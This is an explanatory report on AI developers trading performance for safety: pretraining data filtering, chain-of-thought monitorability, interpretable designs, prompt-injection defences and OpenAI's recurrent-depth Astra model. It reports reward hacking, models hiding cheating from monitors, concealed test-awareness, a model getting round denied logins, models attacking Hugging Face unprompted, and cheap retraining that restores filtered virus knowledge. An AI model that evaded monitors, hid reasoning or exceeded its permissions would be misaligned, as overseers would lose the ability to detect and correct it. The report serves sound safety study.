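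Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a way to avoid training two models, one with dangerous knowledge and one without. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, only the virology group changes. Deleting that group afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology, while vetted users can have a copy with the group intact. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM matched the results of filtering. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

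### Filtering in released language models

These experiments show that filtering can work at small scale, but they do not show that developers accept its drawbacks in products. One of the few documented cases is OpenAI's release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that attackers could retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and that the company could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release.

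*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare figure for such a filter, which roughly halved the text OpenAI used from several biology-related datasets. To test its effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, which was trained on the reduced data, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss-120b did about as well as its general ability would predict.

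The clearest disclosure of filtering in a released model comes with evidence that the filtering had little effect. OpenAI lost no measurable performance and probably gained little safety. The filtering may have had little effect because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because they differed in more than their biology data. Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in that attackers may gain little by putting the missing biology data back. But if the data makes so little difference, OpenAI gave up little by leaving it out.

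Other developers disclose even less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their pre-training secret because of competition and worries about copyright. The system card for Opus 5 is typical in mentioning data cleaning and filtering only in general terms, without specifying whether Anthropic removed hazardous material. Some companies may be giving up more than outsiders can see, but they can't expect credit for it if nobody can check.

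### Viruses left out of biological models

Developers of biological models have been much more open about what they leave out. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the units of genetic code. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. For ethical and safety reasons, the scientists excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. In practice, they left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria.

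The exclusion made Evo 2 much worse in the area its developers had chosen. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports high perplexity on the genomes of the excluded viruses, meaning that the model was poor at predicting the next piece of their genetic code. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, the paper reports no correlation between the model's predictions and how well mutated versions worked in experiments. When testers tried to make Evo 2 produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog. The same weakness makes the model nearly useless to a scientist trying to predict how a human virus will mutate or to design a vaccine against it.

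Evo 2 is a stronger case than gpt-oss of developers knowingly accepting worse performance. Its developers could have included the viruses in the training data. They explained why they had not, and confirmed that the released model was worse as a result. They had no otherwise identical model trained with the viruses, so the exact size of the loss is unknown.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each version ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Filtering out viral proteins lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 on those proteins and barely changed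 it on others. The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger.

But the drop varied widely between virus families. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the correlation fell by 0.342. For the influenza family it fell by only 0.018, probably too little to matter. A filter can therefore look effective on average and still do almost nothing about a virus that worries people.

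The main objection to filtering training data is that anyone who downloads an open model can teach it what its developers left out. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a test in which researchers trained the smaller version of Evo 2 further on a small set of viruses related to the excluded ones. Within 50 steps, it could predict the excluded kind well too. The training took less than an hour on one advanced chip. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance in their largest model for less than $80 of computing. They also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, because even ten thousand training steps are cheap on a model that small.

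Further training can restore part of a skill even when it includes none of the missing material. When Maiwald and colleagues gave their filtered model extra training on mutations in non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original deficit on viral ones, although an unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed well ahead. The partial recovery resembles what happened with cyber skills in Opus 5.

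Defenders of filtering can point out that an attacker needs the right data and the expertise to train a model, as well as computing power. For viruses this argument is rather weak, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost of restoring the skill rose with model size, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it only to about $8,000, which an organised group could easily afford.

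A better reply is to combine filtering with control over the data or the model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, but their models needed data on a family of viruses to predict it well, and did not readily learn it from data on other families. If that holds more widely, restricting access to data on the most dangerous families could make retraining much harder. The Princeton result suggests that the restrictions would have to cover close relatives as well. Restrictions would also work better for new data than for sequences that are already public.

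Keeping the weights private would deal with the objection more directly, because outsiders can't freely retrain a model they can't download. Filtering would still protect such a model against clever prompts. But Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data so that other scientists could build on them, and withholding the weights would probably have set back that goal more than leaving out the viruses did.

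## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Some developers give up performance to keep monitoring how a model reaches its answers. A second AI model can read the first one's written reasoning, or chain of thought, before it acts, and can check far more text than people can. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model during training for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. The monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

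To protect this source of evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic have a rule against grading a model's written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they try to reward or penalise only what the model finally does.

### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Developers have several reasons to grade a model's reasoning. Rewarding brevity would save computing on every answer, and penalising offensive text would make the reasoning fit to show customers. Grading can also improve results. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly.

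But it did not stop cheating, and the monitor could no longer detect most of the remaining cheating. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by changing its behaviour or by leaving the behaviour out of the text. If the behaviour still earns a reward, leaving it out scores better, so a model trained this way may keep the behaviour and stop writing about it.

OpenAI concluded that the small improvement was not worth losing the monitor, and recommended that other developers also avoid strong pressure on the reasoning. It was less categorical about light pressure, which in its experiments could make models more capable and better behaved. It still advised extreme caution, because a developer would struggle to tell when a model had begun to leave things out of its reasoning.

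A second drawback of the rule is that ungraded reasoning may contain text a company does not want to publish. OpenAI suggests having another model summarise or clean it up for users, which takes extra computing and shows users less. But hiding the raw reasoning also helps a company commercially. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) connects it to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A hidden chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a company is sacrificing something for safety. Turning down a training signal that improves results is better evidence. However, OpenAI measured that improvement in an experiment, so the loss in its products is unknown.

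### The monitorability tax

A developer can also accept worse performance in exchange for readable reasoning through its choice of model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. They found that monitors did better with longer reasoning, and that in almost every setting, reading the reasoning was much more effective than looking only at actions and answers.

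They then trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied about a hundredfold, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much it writes before answering, so that they could compare the monitorability of large and small models at the same level of ability. They found that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could usually get about the same ability, and easier monitoring, by running a smaller model at higher effort. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text.

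OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two measures of what this swap gives up, and a rough calculation shows how they fit together. The computing needed for an answer is approximately:

computing ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 200 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, which takes about 400 trillion operations. A model with 20 billion parameters might need 15,000 tokens to do equally well, which takes about 600 trillion operations. Using the smaller model gives the overseer 15 times as much reasoning to read, and the tax is 50% more computing. The tax can also be measured as the performance lost when both models use the same amount of computing. With 600 trillion operations, the large model could write 1,500 tokens and would probably do slightly better than the small one.

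OpenAI describes the trade as slightly lower ability for far more monitorability, but the text of its announcement gives no figure for either. The result also comes from a single training run for each model size, and one of the middle-sized models was noticeably out of line with the rest. The researchers tested ability only on the kinds of problem used in training. They also left waiting time out of the comparison, though a customer might mind the wait for 15,000 tokens more than the price.

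OpenAI wrote that it "may become necessary" to accept this tax as models improve and people use them where more is at stake. It named no product in which it had already done so, so the result measures the tax but doesn't show that OpenAI has accepted it yet. Selling a small reasoning model because it is cheap to run doesn't count as accepting the tax either.

After the model has answered, the developer can instead ask it follow-up questions about what it did. This may take less compute, since the developer generates the extra text only when it wants a closer look. OpenAI found that follow-up questions generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. The gain came mostly from the model's new reasoning, since its direct answers to the questions revealed less.

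### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

DeepSeek did accept a loss in a released model for the sake of more readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. It reasoned well, but its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the successor, DeepSeek added a further reward:

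language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If 900 of the 1,000 words in the model's reasoning are in the target language, DeepSeek adds 0.9 to the rest of the reward. The model therefore gets more reward for staying in one language, even when switching would help it solve the problem.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Scores with the reward were about the same on a mathematics test and slightly lower on a coding test. The paper plots these results as curves and does not state the scores. The experiment shows that DeepSeek knew of a loss in performance, but not how large the loss was in R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

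Comparing R1-Zero with R1 doesn't show how much the language reward affected performance, because DeepSeek changed much else between the two, including adding supervised fine-tuning. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8, down from 88.1) and on the GPQA Diamond science questions (71.5, down from 75.8), but it was far better at competitive programming.

*Think Natively* (2025) also reports this kind of loss. A small model trained to reason in the user's language became more accurate when the researchers removed its language reward, but it then answered every question in English.

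By the tests used for other cases, DeepSeek deliberately accepted and documented a loss of performance in R1, but it is unclear whether it did so for safety or oversight. Its stated reason was that people prefer readable output, which is a benefit to users. Readable text also helps a human overseer, but an AI monitor that knows both languages can probably follow a mixture of English and Chinese. More importantly, even perfectly readable reasoning can leave out what an overseer needs to know.

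Another part of R1's training may have made the reasoning less useful for oversight. DeepSeek graded only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning, but graded the whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI warned against grading reasoning this way. The language reward is less worrying because it depends on which language a word belongs to, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing plainly about misbehaviour in the right language.

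### When developers graded reasoning by accident

Developers with a rule against grading the reasoning did not always follow it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with its restricted model Mythos Preview, disclosed two exceptions. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models for fine-tuning, and filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of them. A technical error had also let the code that calculates rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). Anthropic traced the error to office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It did not know whether the error had significantly changed how the model reasoned.

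The same error had affected two models already on sale, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) lists two earlier incidents. One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because staff were unclear about whether they intended to avoid it.

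Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, contrasted this with OpenAI, which it praised for appearing to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. The praise was premature. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders in some of its training runs had had access to the reasoning. It found the problem by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect such mistakes automatically.

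OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm, mainly because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in monitorability. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons at length, where 1.5% of samples were affected.

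OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with it. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised about releasing the models. The remaining 20% is concern about effects that OpenAI's tests might be too coarse to detect.

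The review gives an example. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the samples where a grader could see its reasoning, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the share of all samples affected would be:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million

(The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model could learn not to mention the goal. Its monitorability score would stay the same, because the rest of its reasoning would be as revealing as before. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff may have read enough of the reasoning to rule out this particular example, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

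The scale of training also matters. OpenAI's measurements could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed a grader's score about 1% of the time. If the training run covered ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, 1% of 1.5% of the run would still be 1.5 billion tokens' worth of pressure on the reasoning. That could be more than almost any published experiment on the problem has used. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments involved more graded samples than any of the affected released models had. The experiments found no substantial change in the properties they tested, but a model's tendency to mention bad intentions may be more sensitive.

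### What it takes to keep the rule

Redwood Research thought that Anthropic's larger error would have been easy to catch. If someone inspects a random sample of what the graders received, and always recognises exposed reasoning, the chance of finding at least one case is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share exposed)ⁿ

where n is the number of samples inspected. The table applies this to a check of 100 samples.

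| Case | Share exposed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% | under 1% |

One person could do such a check in about an afternoon, and it would almost certainly have caught the error that affected three Claude models. It would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, because finding exposure that rare requires automation. Redwood Research suggests changing the reasoning in a stored sample, and nothing else, then running the grader again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The reviewers estimated that setting up a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks, though they admitted they were speculating about Anthropic's internal workings.

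Preventing these accidents would cost a trivial amount compared with training a leading model, so expense can't explain them. More likely, they happened because many teams build training tasks separately and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood Research also points out that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when arguing that Mythos Preview was safe, so protecting it was not a top priority. Anthropic acknowledged in its April update that its process errors showed a standard of rigour that would be inadequate for more capable models.

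The problem then recurred at a smaller scale. Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the leakage at 2.7% of episodes or more for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a check of 100 samples would have only about a 10% chance of finding a case, and a check would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance.

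Detection only helps outsiders if the company reports what it finds. Everything known about these incidents comes from the developers, and the praise for OpenAI shows how little an informed outsider could tell without their help. Redwood Research, an external reviewer, could not assess key claims in OpenAI's draft until the company supplied more information. OpenAI then answered the most important questions in the published version. It withheld the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive and would have helped settle how much pressure the reasoning came under. The reviewer wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

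### The appeal from rival laboratories

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a joint request by researchers from competing companies that developers try to keep models' reasoning readable. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, alongside academics and staff of safety organisations and the UK AI Security Institute. They signed as individuals, so the paper does not bind their employers.

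Their case begins with the transformer, the design used by nearly all leading language models, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has written. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they normally write it in language that people can understand.

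Korbak and colleagues expect several pressures to make a model's written reasoning less useful for oversight. Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary language. Developers might grade the reasoning directly, or affect it indirectly by rewarding polished final answers, since the same weights produce both. New designs such as recurrent depth could let a model do long calculations before it writes anything.

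The paper recommends that developers create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and give those results weight when deciding what to train and release. For example, if monitorability fell later in training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model, even though the later one would presumably be more capable. The paper also allows that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning if grading that reasoning made the model much better behaved.

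Research since then gives that exception some support. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to keep information about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where other training had damaged it, and improved it in undamaged models. If this works in the largest models, a rule against all training of the reasoning would be too broad. Developers would need to distinguish between rewarding a model for revealing more and penalising it for what it reveals.

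The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, endorses a weaker version of the appeal. It recommends that, "all else equal", developers avoid training the reasoning to look nice and prefer designs that need written reasoning. Taken literally, this applies only when the developer loses nothing by complying. The brief goes further in one example, where a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It then adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

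### How much the written reasoning reveals

A sceptic can object that the chain of thought developers are protecting was never reliable, since it need not describe the computation behind a model's answer. Anthropic wrote in its April update that it has little confidence in any leading model to give a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It cited studies in which models left out important and unflattering information.

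In *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, for example, the news site Transformer reported that Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal activity showed Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the text would have missed this suspicion, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

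Anthropic makes the narrower claim that a model can't easily do long step-by-step work on a subject while keeping the subject out of its text. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which should have destroyed any code hidden in the original wording, the model did just as well. Anthropic also found that meaningless filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", helped the model slightly, so some useful computation doesn't depend on what the text contains. But the model can't build one step on another that way, so this computation is much weaker than written reasoning.

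On this evidence, readable reasoning is most valuable against harms that take long planning, such as a sustained effort to sabotage research undetected. It protects much less against a harmful act that a model can choose in a single step. Korbak and colleagues warn that more tasks will fall into that group as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

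## Choosing a more easily inspected design

How much a model has to write down depends partly on its design, which the developer chooses before training. Some designs make a system easier to inspect or restrict, but they usually make it less capable or require more computing. Developers faced this choice long before language models existed, and one of the clearest early cases comes from medicine.

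### A less accurate model for pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a group of American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate model was a neural network. It scored 0.86 on one set of patient records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5.

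The team judged the neural network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Logistic regression adds up one weight for each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁ × (age) + b₂ × (has asthma) + …

If a model gives each fact about a patient a single weight, a doctor can check whether that weight makes sense. In a neural network, each fact affects the result through many interacting weights, so there is no single number to check.

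The team's worry came from a different model, which produced readable rules. It had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

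The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably also come to treat asthma as protective. The team could have corrected this, but they knew about the problem only because another model was readable, and they could not tell what similar errors the network contained. Logistic regression also treated asthma as protective, but anyone reading its weights could see this and fix it.

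The gap of 0.09 probably overstates what patients lost. The team measured accuracy on records in which asthma patients had died less often, so a model scored better for learning the dangerous pattern, just as it did for learning useful ones.

The choice appears to meet all the tests for a knowing sacrifice, although this account dates from about 20 years later and Caruana worked on the original project. By 2015, a team that insisted on a readable model might not have had to give up any accuracy. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of readable model, which replaces each fixed weight with a curve that doctors can inspect. It scored about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression, and did slightly better than the less readable methods they tested.

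### Designs that stayed in the laboratory

Nobody has found a way to make a large language model readable with a similarly small loss of performance. One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as a programming symbol and a French phrase, so researchers learn little from seeing that it is active.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce this by changing the function that sets how active each neuron is:

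new activity = old activity × softmax(old activities)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and the largest number gets the largest share. The design then multiplies each neuron's value by its share, so four neurons that start at 5, 1, 1 and 1 end up at about 4.7, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The strongest neuron stays active and the others nearly switch off, which discourages the model from spreading one idea across many neurons.

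In blind tests, the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%. But the change alone made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Anthropic recovered almost all of that loss by adding a step that rescales the neurons' activations afterwards. The researchers suspected that this step also let the model keep some information in barely active neurons and amplify it later. If so, part of the apparent gain in interpretability came from moving the confusing information to where people were less likely to notice it.

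OpenAI accepted a much larger loss of efficiency in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. This let them trace how a model did a simple task, such as choosing the right kind of closing quotation mark. The set of parts needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. That would be impractical for a leading commercial model, but OpenAI built these to study how models work.

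Restricting what an AI system can do may be more practical than making it readable. Google DeepMind's CaMeL takes this approach to protect AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from the untrusted text but can't use tools.

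Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a new step, such as deleting files, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The attacker could still replace the address, so CaMeL records where each piece of data came from, and a separate program checks this record against security rules before the email goes out.

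CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. A bank might accept the lower completion rate and higher token use for an agent that handles payments. CaMeL also works with existing models, so a developer would not need to train a new one.

All three designs were research projects, and none of the papers reports using its design in a product. The papers measure the performance lost to inspection or restriction, but they don't show that a developer was willing to accept that loss. Of these groups, only the pneumonia team chose the worse-performing option for actual use.

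### How recurrent depth works

Developers can also change a design in ways that improve performance but make the system harder to inspect. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, is the leading example.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers only once, so it has to write down intermediate results to continue a long calculation. A model with recurrent depth sends its internal results back through some or all of the same layers before it writes anything. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in 2026, runs each token through its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layers of processing without storing more weights.

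Such a model has less need to write out intermediate results. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do five of them in one pass through its layers. It needs four passes, so it must write at least three intermediate results before the answer. If it loops through the layers twice and can do ten steps at a time, it needs to write only one. It may still write more, but an overseer can't count on seeing the other two.

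Developers want recurrent depth because it makes a model of a given size more capable. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. *SMELT* (2026), a stricter comparison, held computing per token, number of parameters and memory use roughly equal, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training. *SMELT*'s estimate is probably a better guide to what a leading developer would give up by avoiding the technique, because such a developer would already have an efficient ordinary design.

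Extra layers raise the same oversight concern as extra loops. A 60-layer model that runs through its layers twice does about as much computation without writing it out as an ordinary 120-layer model. But loops are easier to add. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train and store more layers, whereas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a small looped model with an average of 32 loops and could then run it with 64.

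### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for a model's internal reasoning in a form people can't read.

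Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

The statement rules out the worst fears, because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write down much of its work on hard problems. But it is less precise than it sounds, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth and "within a factor of two" covers anything from half that depth to double. The statement would still be true if Astra were four times as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol at the bottom of this range and Astra at the top. It also does not rule out OpenAI running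 Astra with more loops later.

When OpenAI released Astra, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in how much the chain of thought reveals. OpenAI used the tests it had published in December 2025, with a few additions. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that saw everything also generally did worse. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra.

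Much of the fall in monitorability came from Astra's reasoning being much shorter than Sol's at the same effort setting, and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, so a developer could probably recover some of the lost monitorability by running it at higher effort, which would use more computing. In a few tests, though, Astra's reasoning was less revealing even when it was as long as Sol's.

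The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes of difficulty, while Sol could solve about half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring or make any claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

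OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved. On 54,218 simulated tasks based on its employees' work, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitors relied on the models' written reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour they missed. In one test of the models' actions, Sol tried to get around barriers such as a denied login in 64% of attempts, compared with 19% for Astra. Such tests suggest that the improvement is at least partly real, though Astra also recognised more often that it was being tested.

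OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including work for outside customers, at what it called a "significant compute cost". It also had no plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, which would have been faster but would have left monitors with only its actions to inspect. OpenAI called Astra's ability to work without reasoning concerning for monitorability, but did not explicitly say this was why it withheld the setting.

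OpenAI warned that if the decline in monitorability continued, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo pointed out that the company did not explain how it would define the limit. OpenAI would also decide for itself when other evidence is good enough to meet the exception. The commitment still has some substance, because outsiders can compare OpenAI's published monitorability results from one model to the next.

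### Did OpenAI break a norm?

Critics reacted strongly to the first report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Both wrote before Pachocki gave any figure for Astra's depth.

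Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and extend it until models could do nearly all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Investigators reconstructed what happened largely by reading the models' reasoning.

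TNW (2026) reported that people on both sides had helped write the 2025 appeal to keep reasoning readable. They included Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, as well as Tomek Korbak, who was then at the UK AI Security Institute and now defends OpenAI's position as an employee. In the appeal, Korbak and colleagues named recurrent depth as a threat but did not ask for a ban on it. They asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results and take them into account.

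By that standard, OpenAI complied in part, since it tested Astra and disclosed a bad result. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI gave that result enough weight, because outsiders have seen no comparison of Astra with and without the technique. The charge that OpenAI broke an agreed rule therefore seems too strong. If the report about the design is right, it is more plausible that OpenAI took a step towards less readable reasoning for the sake of performance.

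OpenAI may also have made a sacrifice by limiting the number of loops, since more loops might have made Astra more capable or cheaper to run. The company has not described the version it turned down or said how much better it would have been. However, Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop added too little to justify the extra computing. If OpenAI would have chosen the same limit for efficiency anyway, the limit was not a sacrifice.

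OpenAI's main defence is that the decline came from growing ability. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which OpenAI has to supervise, and this makes the rule against grading the reasoning less clear. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

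The last of these causes doesn't clearly conflict with the critics' explanation. Extra depth is one way to make a model more capable before it writes anything, so a looped design could be part of what Pachocki calls better pre-training.

OpenAI's system card also makes a narrower denial than its researchers have. In it, the company is "quite confident" that changes to the design did not particularly cause a related change, Astra's greater ability to control what its reasoning contains. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability itself to greater intelligence, not to the design. OpenAI does have some evidence on control, which increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. The design presumably stayed the same throughout that training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. But a deeper model might still learn this kind of control more easily.

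A rough calculation shows that depth could matter a lot. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated from open models that about 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without written reasoning. The UK institute's result for Astra was about 8.6 times Sol's, or 3.1 doublings:

extra depth needed = 1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3

On this estimate, a model a little over twice as deep as Sol could account for the whole jump, and a difference that large is consistent with Pachocki's statement. But the estimate is uncertain, because open models with more layers also differ in other ways, and reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Redwood Research was similarly cautious, saying that the cause of the decline is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

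### Evidence that could settle it

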